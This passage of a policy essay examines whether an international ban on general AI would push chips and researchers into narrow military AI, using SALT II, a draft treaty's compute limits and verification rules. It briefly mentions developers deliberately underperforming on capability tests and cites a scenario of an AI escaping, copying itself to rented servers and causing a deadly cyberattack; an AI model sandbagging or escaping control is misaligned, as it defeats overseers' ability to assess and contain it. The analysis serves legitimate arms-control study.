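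The Soviet Union consistently said that the bomber's range and design ruled this out, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978). In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President’s Assistant*, Kissinger reported a Soviet claim that the Backfire's range was 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres. The treaty text published by NTI gives the shortest distance between the two mainlands as 5,500 kilometres. If the Soviet figure meant how far the Backfire could fly and still return, a one-way flight could cover at most 4,800 kilometres, which is still too short, though a single refuelling might make up the difference. The Soviets could therefore have been right about the aircraft as they meant to use it, while the Americans were right about what it could do after a simple modification.

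Kissinger tried to link the bomber to American cruise missiles. He pointed out that the bomber's claimed range was close to the 2,500 kilometres in an American proposal on ship-launched cruise missiles, which the United States was willing to treat as strategic weapons. According to a memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library, Ford administration officials also considered signing a treaty in 1976 and leaving both weapons for later talks.

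The two governments settled the matter outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental range. *The Selling of SALT* (Christman, 1979), an essay that supports the treaty, adds that the Soviets promised not to extend the bomber's reach by means such as in-flight refuelling. Brezhnev also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty, according to the record published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

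The production limit probably mattered more than the promise about refuelling, because mechanics can refit a probe. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, equal to nearly 9 per cent of the 2,250 ceiling. If the Air Force was right about the bomber, the production limit at least bounded the size of the American mistake.

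### Heavy missiles and the 600-kilometre rule

The two countries had a similar dispute over missiles. SALT I barred them from converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, based on volume, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviets then replaced some light missiles with the much larger SS-19, which the Defense Department said was among the new missiles that worried it most.

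SALT II defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile then deployed. The definition was clear, but it let the Soviet Union keep a missile it had deployed by exploiting the earlier gap. An AI treaty that lets owners keep existing general models would make a similar concession.

SALT II drew the line for cruise missiles at a range of 600 kilometres, a figure reached by bargaining rather than a natural boundary between tactical and strategic weapons. Kissinger described talks in which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, first claimed the Soviets had always assumed that their own proposal would ban all land-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. After a long argument, he agreed to consider banning only those above 2,500 kilometres, or allowing any range short of intercontinental. Christman recalls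 that cruise missiles improved "literally by the month" and nearly wrecked the treaty, so negotiators put the hardest limits in a temporary protocol.

The negotiators had three ways to make such lines easier to enforce, one of which was a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. Bombers equipped with cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres counted towards the same limit of 1,320 as missiles with MIRVs.

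A crude counting rule can still work. This one counted bombers carrying cruise missiles and missiles with MIRVs toward the same limit. *Reckless Concession*, a press article in the CIA's files, predicted that it would probably end the American cruise missile programme. The United States had deployed or planned 1,286 missiles with MIRVs, which left room for only 34 bombers. It still equipped 130 bombers with cruise missiles while staying within the limit. When it exceeded the limit in 1986, *Time* identified the aircraft responsible as the 131st B-52 to carry cruise missiles.

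Another remedy was to make different weapons look different. The US Air Force added a curved fairing to the wing roots of B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could distinguish them from other B-52s. The remedy worked only for differences visible from outside. Christman notes that satellites could check a missile's size, weight, number of stages and type of fuel, but not the gyroscopes and computers that made it accurate.

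Side assurances, such as Brezhnev's statement, covered what the other two methods could not. They were useful when both sides could tolerate some uncertainty and observe at least part of what the other had promised.

### Counting computation

A compute threshold is a counting rule for AI. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training computation as:

6 × parameters × training tokens

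Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are pieces of data, such as parts of words. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, about two to produce the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the model. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow such a run only with monitoring and approval.

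The next table applies the formula to five hypothetical military systems. It treats small image patches as tokens, so the figures for image models are especially rough.

| Hypothetical system | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that recognises ships | 50 million | 10 billion | 3 × 10^18 | Free |
| Small language model that turns spoken orders into drone commands | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
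| Language model that sorts intelligence reports | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Legal with approval |
| Model that analyses satellite images of the whole world | 10 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
| General model for military planning | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |

Most software for guiding drones and recognising targets would fall well below the limits. But computation measures a model's scale, not its generality. The satellite model takes as many FLOP as the general planner, although it could not write a sentence. The small language model could discuss many subjects, though not very well, and it needs no approval.

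The draft counts operations at a standard precision or as a raw total, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower the count by using less precise arithmetic. But its thresholds apply to each training run, and its definitions leave unclear whether several runs on one model count together, so developers may be able to stay under a threshold by splitting up the training. An army could also break the reporting rule in secret. An owner may keep up to 16 H100 chips outside declared facilities. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips could train the model for intelligence reports in about six weeks.

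Better algorithms would weaken the line further. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a run of 10^22 FLOP will match today's run of 10^24 in a little over four years. Armed forces could then train, without telling anyone, models as capable as the largest the draft now allows. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and AI has since sped up AI research. If the computation needed fell ninefold a year, the same change would take about two years.

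Regulators could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years regulators would have to cut the ceiling from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would ban the model for intelligence reports. As the limit fell, it would catch more narrow systems because of their size alone. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this by slowing algorithmic progress, but that progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

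### Testing what a system can do

A definition based on capability would avoid confusing size with generality. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. The words about modification address the Backfire problem, because a general model with a filter that blocks non-military questions would still count if engineers could easily remove the filter.

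The main objection is that existing AI may already meet the summary's definition of superintelligence. Sanders announced the legislation on 3 September 2026, the same day OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, the definition covers a product that was already on the market when the sponsors introduced the bill.

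The bill's list of precursor traits is wider still. Reason reports that it covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to pause advanced AI now. But a government that wanted to keep its current models would have to interpret the list leniently, and its armed forces could then use the same interpretation for new ones.

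Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has a narrower definition. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it as AI that can operate alone for long periods in open-ended environments, equals or beats people in most domains, and could modify itself to escape human control. A military system that only advised officers might fall outside this definition, even if it were as capable as one that acted alone.

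However a treaty defined general AI, someone would have to test systems against the definition. Scher and colleagues point out that new ways of prompting an old model could make it perform much better, so a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of it. A military developer would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the test. And testing a finished model may be too late if the ban is meant to stop anyone from building it.

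### Seeing inside a classified programme

A treaty could instead permit systems according to their use. SALT II had a small exception of this kind. One of its protocol's understandings on pilotless aircraft did not apply to target drones, which gunners use for practice (CVCE, 1979). But Christman writes that negotiators did not pursue limits on defences against strategic bombers because they could not draft them without also affecting ordinary battlefield defences.

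For AI, an inspector would have to find out what a system is for. Suppose a Chinese inspector visits an American data centre whose operator has declared that it trains models to recognise ships. The inspector can count the chips and measure their power use without seeing any secrets. The cables also help show whether the site is used for training or inference, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips. These checks could show that the site was training a large model, but not whether the model was learning to recognise ships or to write computer code.

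To learn that, inspectors would have to examine the training and the model themselves. They could rerun part of the declared training and compare the results, or give the finished model tasks unrelated to ships. But the training images might reveal what American satellites can see, and China would learn from the model's mistakes how to hide its ships.

The draft protects against this inconsistently. It requires the treaty's technical body to keep sensitive information secure when it tests models, and bars other countries from accessing a model without its owner's permission. But another article requires the body to pass everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, to the United States and China, so the Pentagon would have to assume that China might see the test results.

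An undeclared site would be harder still. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Every member of the Executive Council must agree to each inspection, and the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own military. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies may not be able to see what a rival does inside military facilities. They hope that whistleblowers, offered asylum by other countries, would reveal some of what the agencies miss.

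The draft's toughest provision requires the owner of a declared site to switch off its chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how the site uses them. This gives a defence ministry a reason to cooperate, but it could also shut down a legitimate programme that is too secret for inspectors to clear.

### A battle planner as a test case

Suppose an army takes a 100-billion-parameter general model that predates the treaty and trains it further on 15 billion tokens of orders, maps and exercise reports, or about 30 million pages at 500 tokens a page. The army then blocks questions on other subjects and calls the result a narrow battle-planning system.

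The system is legal under the draft's computation limits. The further training takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, so it needs no approval, and the draft does not restrict running old models. With approval, the army could train on up to about 167 billion tokens before reaching the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

The system is probably still general in its capabilities. Further training on military documents adds knowledge without removing most of what the model already knew, and engineers could remove the filter. Planning a campaign is also a broad task that involves transport, weather, politics and guessing what an enemy will do. That task is uncomfortably close to the draft's definition of superintelligence, which is based on the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

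The system looks narrow if judged by its use, since it has one customer and one purpose. But if the army developed better methods for long-term planning, those methods might also improve general models, and the draft treaty would then restrict the research. An inspector would have to judge whether a classified technique would work outside the army, which is hard to do without learning how the technique works.

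Restricting the data would do more to keep the model narrow if the army trained it from scratch. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take about 2 billion pages of text, and probably no army has that much useful military text. The army would have to add ordinary books and websites, which would make the model more general, or accept a weaker planner.

A rule like the one for MIRVs could settle this case by counting any system built from a general model as general, whatever data its owner later trained it on. Inspectors could often check this by comparing a declared system's parameters with those of known general models, since a small amount of further training usually changes them only slightly. But the rule would also cover systems such as Maven with Claude built in, so armed forces would have to give up tools they already use or win an exemption.

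### The case that the line can hold

Supporters of a ban can reply that a treaty has to prevent superintelligence, not decide whether every system is narrow. It can do this by setting a low limit and accepting that some harmless systems will exceed it. Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits partly because such limits prevent disputes over what words mean, such as whether an army's model is "narrow".

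The head of the technical body could also move the line by lowering the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, although a longer change would need American and Chinese consent. A disguised programme would also be limited by its need for chips and researchers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice if several hundred of them disappeared into a military laboratory.

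SALT II gives this argument some support. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), both countries observed the treaty's limits until 1986, even though neither ratified it and they never agreed on what the Backfire bomber could do. An imprecise line was good enough because neither side could gain a decisive advantage from the bombers the treaty left out.

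That reply is convincing for large new training runs, which need chips that inspectors can count. It is much weaker for models that already exist, because an army can adapt one with few chips and run it legally. The comparison with the Backfire also fails if a small breach could matter a lot. Thirty extra bombers a year could not transform the nuclear balance, but a hidden advance in algorithms might let a small team build the general AI the treaty was meant to prevent.

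## Would idle researchers and chips move into defence work?

A ban on general AI would leave the chips that train new models, and the researchers who design those models, without their main work. The chips would go to whoever paid for them, but researchers can refuse a job, and many lack the citizenship that classified work requires. The share of chips that moves into defence could therefore be very different from the share of researchers.

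### The draft treaty's rules for chips

Under Article V of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more processing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must sit in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Chips form a cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection to each other or work on the same task. Each country has 120 days to list its clusters and bring them into declared sites, and must update the list every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, but a government must give 14 days' notice before any of them move. Article VI adds monitoring of chip factories and lets the United States and China jointly cap yearly production.

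The chips could go on running existing models, but legal training would keep few of them busy. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest legal training run would then take:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in seven hours. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, which cuts the total to about 281,000 chip-hours.

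The world has far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Keeping a tenth of the running chips busy for a year would take about 20,000 training runs of the largest legal size, or about two million of the largest size that needs no approval. The stock has grown since then. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year. At that rate, total sales would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

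Most of these chips would stay in use, because they already do something other than train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers in December 2025 that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI split its computing about evenly that year between research and serving customers. If the other four did the same, a ban would have freed about 3 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the running stock. The true number would be somewhat lower, because small experiments and safety tests would remain legal.

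The United States would have many more idle chips than China. About 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Who would use the idle chips?

Civilian customers would probably take most of the idle researchers and chips at first. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI-generated text and code is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices rose about 30 per cent in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another. The owner of an idle AI chip could rent it to a business the next day, whereas navies in 1922 had no civilian use for their battlecruiser hulls and turned some into aircraft carriers.

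This demand might not last. Some customers pay for AI because they expect it to improve, so if models stopped improving, chips could become cheap for defence ministries to rent. New chips would also keep arriving unless the treaty's members capped production. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

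Armed forces would need very few chips to train narrow models. The hypothetical ship-recognition model of 3 × 10^18 FLOP would take about two hours to train on one chip. Weapons also carry modest computing hardware. The Russian Lancet attack drone, for example, tracks its targets with a small commercial Nvidia module, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024).

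Surveillance and intelligence analysis could use many more chips, because they run models continuously. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters processes one frame a second from each camera, and each frame contains 500 image patches. At two operations per parameter for each patch, a camera needs 10^12 operations a second, so one chip can handle 400 cameras. A network of 100 million cameras would need 250,000 chips, about 8 per cent of the idle stock. Text analysis would need fewer chips. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 chips running an existing model with 100 billion parameters could process about 3.5 billion pages a day. These figures optimistically assume that the chips run as efficiently as in training, but a government could probably still expand its surveillance greatly with a small share of the chips a ban would free.

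Simulation is a more limited use for idle chips, because many physical simulations, including those of nuclear explosions, need high-precision arithmetic, and AI chips are built for speed at low precision. Engineers can still train a drone's autopilot in millions of simulated flights, and the draft leaves unclear whether the operations that run the simulator count towards its limits.

### Would inspectors see the shift?

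The rules on clusters apply to armed forces as well as companies, so a transfer of 50,000 chips from a company to an air base would appear in the treaty's records. Transfers within a member country carry a presumption of approval, although China could veto one. But the Pentagon could rent companies' chips without moving them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all of them except Meta already share a Pentagon cloud contract. To detect such a rental, inspectors would have to notice a change in the work the chips were doing, and they would have less access at sensitive sites.

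The draft's commentary also mentions that the American government could take private chips for public use if it paid their owners. A government that did so to enforce the ban would then own the chips, and its armed forces would be an obvious user.

Secret military clusters would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100. Public evidence is less complete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. That would be enough for almost any narrow weapon, so an army with such a cluster would have little need for the millions of chips companies no longer used.

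### How many researchers are there, and what can they do?

Scher and colleagues based their estimate of 5,000 researchers at leading companies on the published contributor lists of six models. The lists name 2,708 people, and the rest of the estimate allows for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to count. About four-fifths of the people listed worked on American models and the rest on Chinese ones. If the whole group splits the same way, about 4,000 of the 5,000 work for American companies. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have grown since. The core group is much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model.

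Many of the 5,000 would keep their jobs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. As long as customers kept paying for existing models, companies would need staff to run and secure them, and to adapt them within the treaty's limits.

Some of the researchers' skills suit narrow weapons well. People who train image models could work on target recognition, and specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, could work on drone control. Engineers who shrink models to run on cheap chips would be especially useful, because drones can carry only limited computing hardware. The experience companies value most, training one model on 100,000 chips, would have almost no legal use under a ban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list facial recognition, navigation and robotics among the civilian techniques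 also used in weapons, and many people outside the frontier companies know those fields. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. A defence ministry that wanted better drones could have recruited from that larger group before any ban.

### Would they take the jobs?

AI staff have sometimes refused military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Other contractors took over, so the work continued. Company policies have since loosened. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that some limits remain. The Google letter is a poor guide to how staff would behave after a ban, because its signers could object and still keep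 well-paid civilian jobs.

Pay would be less of an obstacle to moving into defence work than it is now. Epoch AI describes the "enormous compensation packages" that Meta offered top researchers in 2025. Those offers reflected a race to build general AI, which a ban would end. The main American civil service pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, but defence start-ups can pay more and offer shares.

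Citizenship is a harder obstacle to overcome, because American security clearances generally go only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, found in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 37 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. A first degree is only a rough sign of citizenship, and some of those with foreign degrees will have become American citizens. Unclassified drone work would not need a clearance, but export rules restrict what companies may share with foreign employees.

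The draft treaty would make the best-known researchers awkward to hire. Article IX lets the technical body monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research, and lets American and Chinese officials interview them. It also allows both countries to place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A drone company that hired a whole frontier team might therefore have to accept a Chinese auditor, which would give the Pentagon good reason to prefer less prominent engineers.

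### What displaced scientists did before

The closest precedent is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left thousands of weapons scientists with little pay. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, though far fewer probably went. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say they would consider it. But moving to one of those countries is a drastic step, whereas an American engineer could join a defence company without leaving the country.

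Small sums can keep scientists in civilian research. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) studied a programme funded by George Soros that gave about $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. Scientists qualified only if they had published enough, so Ganguli could compare those just above and just below the cutoff. For scientists near the cutoff, the grant more than doubled publications and made them more likely to stay in science. Sums that small worked because Russian salaries had collapsed, and AI researchers would expect far more. Governments also tried to keep scientists in civilian work by setting up the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

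American evidence suggests that a defence budget buys less research when scientists are scarce. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used survey data on American workers from a period that included the military build-up of the 1980s and the first cuts after the Cold War. When the government spent more on research, much of the money went into higher pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering, because the number of scientists could not grow quickly. Goolsbee calculated that ignoring this effect could make research spending look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it was. A ban on general AI would make more researchers available, so the same defence budget would hire more people.

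Unlike the Soviet scientists, who lost their income because their state ran out of money, AI researchers under a ban would have rich employers and several legal fields to enter. The draft also gives governments a reason to fund safety research, because progress there is a condition for lifting the ban. If governments funded that research well from the start, fewer people would be available for defence work.

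### How much would reach defence?

Multiplying three shares, each of them a judgement, gives a rough estimate of how many of the 4,000 researchers at American companies would move into defence work. The low figure for clearance is close to MacroPolo's figure for the share of researchers with American first degrees, and the middle figure for willingness is slightly above the 20 per cent in Ball and Gerber's survey.

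| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could get a clearance | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Of those, have suitable skills | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Of those, would leave for defence work | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share who move | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| Number who move | 80 | 325 | 960 |

Even the low figure could matter if it included a few dozen good engineers, who can write guidance software for a very large number of drones. The high figure would require a government willing to pay for it. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year with overheads, the $4.5 billion the Pentagon requested for drone software and interfaces would pay for 9,000, including those already doing this work. If the Pentagon's drone group received only about $4 billion in total and spent the same share of its budget on software, it could pay for about 670.

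China has fewer frontier researchers, roughly 1,000, but might move a larger share of them into defence work. Citizenship requirements would exclude few of them, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that major Chinese universities already take part in AI weapons programmes. If 10 to 50 per cent moved, defence would gain 100 to 500 people.

How many idle chips would move into defence depends mostly on the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's planned data centres. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, half of the Arsenal's $46 billion would buy about 740,000 chips, a quarter of the 3 million that a ban would free. Without the Arsenal, a fifth of the $12.5 billion requested for other AI and command networks would buy 80,000, or about 3 per cent. Both figures could be higher, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power. But the Pentagon planned the Arsenal when no ban was expected.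 If it bought idle chips instead of new ones, the ban would make the programme cheaper without moving any effort into it.

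## What do analysts predict would follow a ban?

Analysts who write about a ban mostly ask whether states would sign and obey it, not what their armed forces would do instead. One reason may be that different people study bans and military AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that research on AI and war has focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI, whereas proposals for a ban are about general AI. Existing arguments still imply four outcomes: states might move effort into permitted weapons, keep developing general AI in secret, change little because armies adopt technology slowly, or compete less in every field.

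### Four predictions

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) comes close to the first prediction. It argues that a treaty on superintelligence should cover only projects that build frontier general systems, because a treaty on all AI would be infeasible. It suggests separate agreements on autonomous drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems that could develop biological weapons. Those agreements would be needed only if states still wanted such weapons after the treaty, but displacement would also require the treaty to lead states to build more of them.

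The separate agreements may never be reached. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and calls a complete ban on its military uses unlikely, though governments might prohibit some of them. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, and recommends that the two sides agree on red lines.

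Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that describe traditional arms control as a poor fit for general AI. One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. Under that distinction, unlike under a ban on general AI, being narrow would not be enough to make an attack drone legal.

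A state could have good reason to give up general AI and still want better weapons. Critics of a moratorium say that each state would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question this, and finds that the key variable is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. A simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows why. Suppose a state could build superintelligence after its rival had stopped. It would gain a prize worth 1 if it kept control and suffer a loss of L if it did not. If q is the chance of losing control, building pays only when:

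(1 − q) > q × L

A state with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a general AI should stop building it if losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning the race would be good. If the chance is 50 per cent, it should stop if losing control would be any worse than winning would be good. But an ordinary attack drone carries almost no risk of this kind, so a state still gains by building one. Fear of losing control could therefore sustain a ban on general AI without reducing the rivalry that makes states want drones.

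The second prediction is that states would work on general AI in secret. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects and countries that stay outside their proposed treaty as the two main threats to it. They think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet but could appear as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. A state working secretly on general AI would have less effort to spare for narrow weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a country that expects a large and lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

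The third prediction follows from Scharre's view that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces often resist new ways of fighting, as the cavalry resisted tanks. He expects the shift to large-scale machine warfare to take decades. If he is right, a sudden supply of engineers and chips would not change armies much for years. The Pentagon has been slow to commit its extra funds for 2025, which supports this view.

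But Scharre's argument about how fast armies change does not settle whether a ban would shift effort into narrow military AI, because a ministry can hire engineers and buy drones long before its officers know how to use them. Organisation also constrains armies less in wartime. In Scharre's account, Ukraine neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

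The Pentagon is also trying to remove the obstacles to adoption. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a January 2026 order to create an "AI-first" force whose systems can take new components at "commercial velocity". An order does not change habits by itself, but it shows that leaders want to fix slow adoption. A ban might even help them, because officers could spend years learning to use a fixed set of general models instead of adjusting to a new one every few months. Military use of AI would then grow without any new effort moving into it.

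The fourth prediction is that a ban would calm the wider rivalry. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce geopolitical instability as well as the danger from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to general AI would speed up military AI, leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and make each side fear that the other was about to overtake it. Without the race, those pressures should ease.

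This prediction may have cause and effect backwards, because governments that could agree on such a ban would probably already be on better terms. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Historical studies support this view, finding that states tend to sign arms agreements when their build-ups are already slowing. A ban could still remove the fear that a rival will suddenly win everything, even if disputes such as the one over Taiwan remained.

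Surveys and scenario exercises have covered related questions. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That forecast is now old, and many people expect this to happen much sooner. It also doesn't cover how defence ministries would respond to a ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes hypothetical ways a halt might come about, which it considers plausible but not necessarily its main predictions. In one, an AI system escapes, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people, and governments take this as a warning of worse to come. To test whether a ban would push states towards narrow military AI, a war game could give teams playing two defence ministries fixed budgets and compare what they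 bought with and without a ban.

### A verified agreement, a national law and a declaration

The most plausible prediction depends on the kind of ban. Under a verified agreement between the United States and China, with inspectors monitoring chips, a defence ministry would find it hard to train a large general model but could build as many drones as it could afford, and it would expect its rival to do the same. A shift to narrow military AI is most likely under this kind of ban, because cheating is difficult and the permitted weapons would still help each country compete with the other.

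The ministry would also prepare for the agreement to end. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Few ministries could assemble a research team in that time, so they would want to keep one employed in case a new race began. Narrow military projects would be a legal way to do that, which would account for some of the displacement.

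Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A treaty that let owners keep their existing models but banned training better ones could preserve that gap for years. The Chinese armed forces might then have a further motive to turn to drones or cyber weapons, to offset the American lead.

A milder agreement might move very few engineers and chips out of general AI. Daley considers one in which two governments declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but neither has to stop training. Each would get warning of what the other was doing.

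A law that bound only the United States would put the Pentagon in a worse position. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the law took effect in January 2028, China could catch up around July, but the next American budget year would not begin until October. The Pentagon could move some money sooner, but the United States would lose its lead before a large shift into drones had produced much. China would have no new reason to move effort out of general AI, and could use its newer models to improve its weapons.

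The Pentagon would probably ask for an exemption before it asked for more drones. If Congress granted one, researchers might move from companies into military work on general AI, the opposite of what a ban's supporters want. If Congress refused, the Pentagon would have a strong motive to build up permitted weapons and press for repeal.

A declaration without checks would leave both ministries free to continue in secret. Finke expects that if states had no means of enforcing a ban, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A ministry that doubted its rival's word would want at least a small hidden programme. It could not easily hide the work of a whole industry, since companies sell their models publicly and their staff change jobs. But it could disguise a general project as a classified programme for narrow weapons, and outsiders might then think the ban had pushed the state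 into narrow military AI.

| Kind of ban | What a defence ministry could do | What it would probably want most | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified US-China agreement | Build narrow weapons and run existing general models | An edge in permitted weapons, and a team ready to restart | Largest |
| American law alone | Build narrow weapons, unless the law exempts military general AI | An exemption or repeal | Some in the United States, little in China |
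| Declaration without checks | Build narrow weapons and continue general AI in secret | A hidden general programme | Small, but easy to overestimate |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to a ban. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written shortly before the 2026 talks, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. An official dialogue that opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed.

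Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant, predicted that the first meeting would solve no major problems but might try to define a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the meeting took place in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

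After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments committed in writing to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but none of these commitments limits what either country may build.

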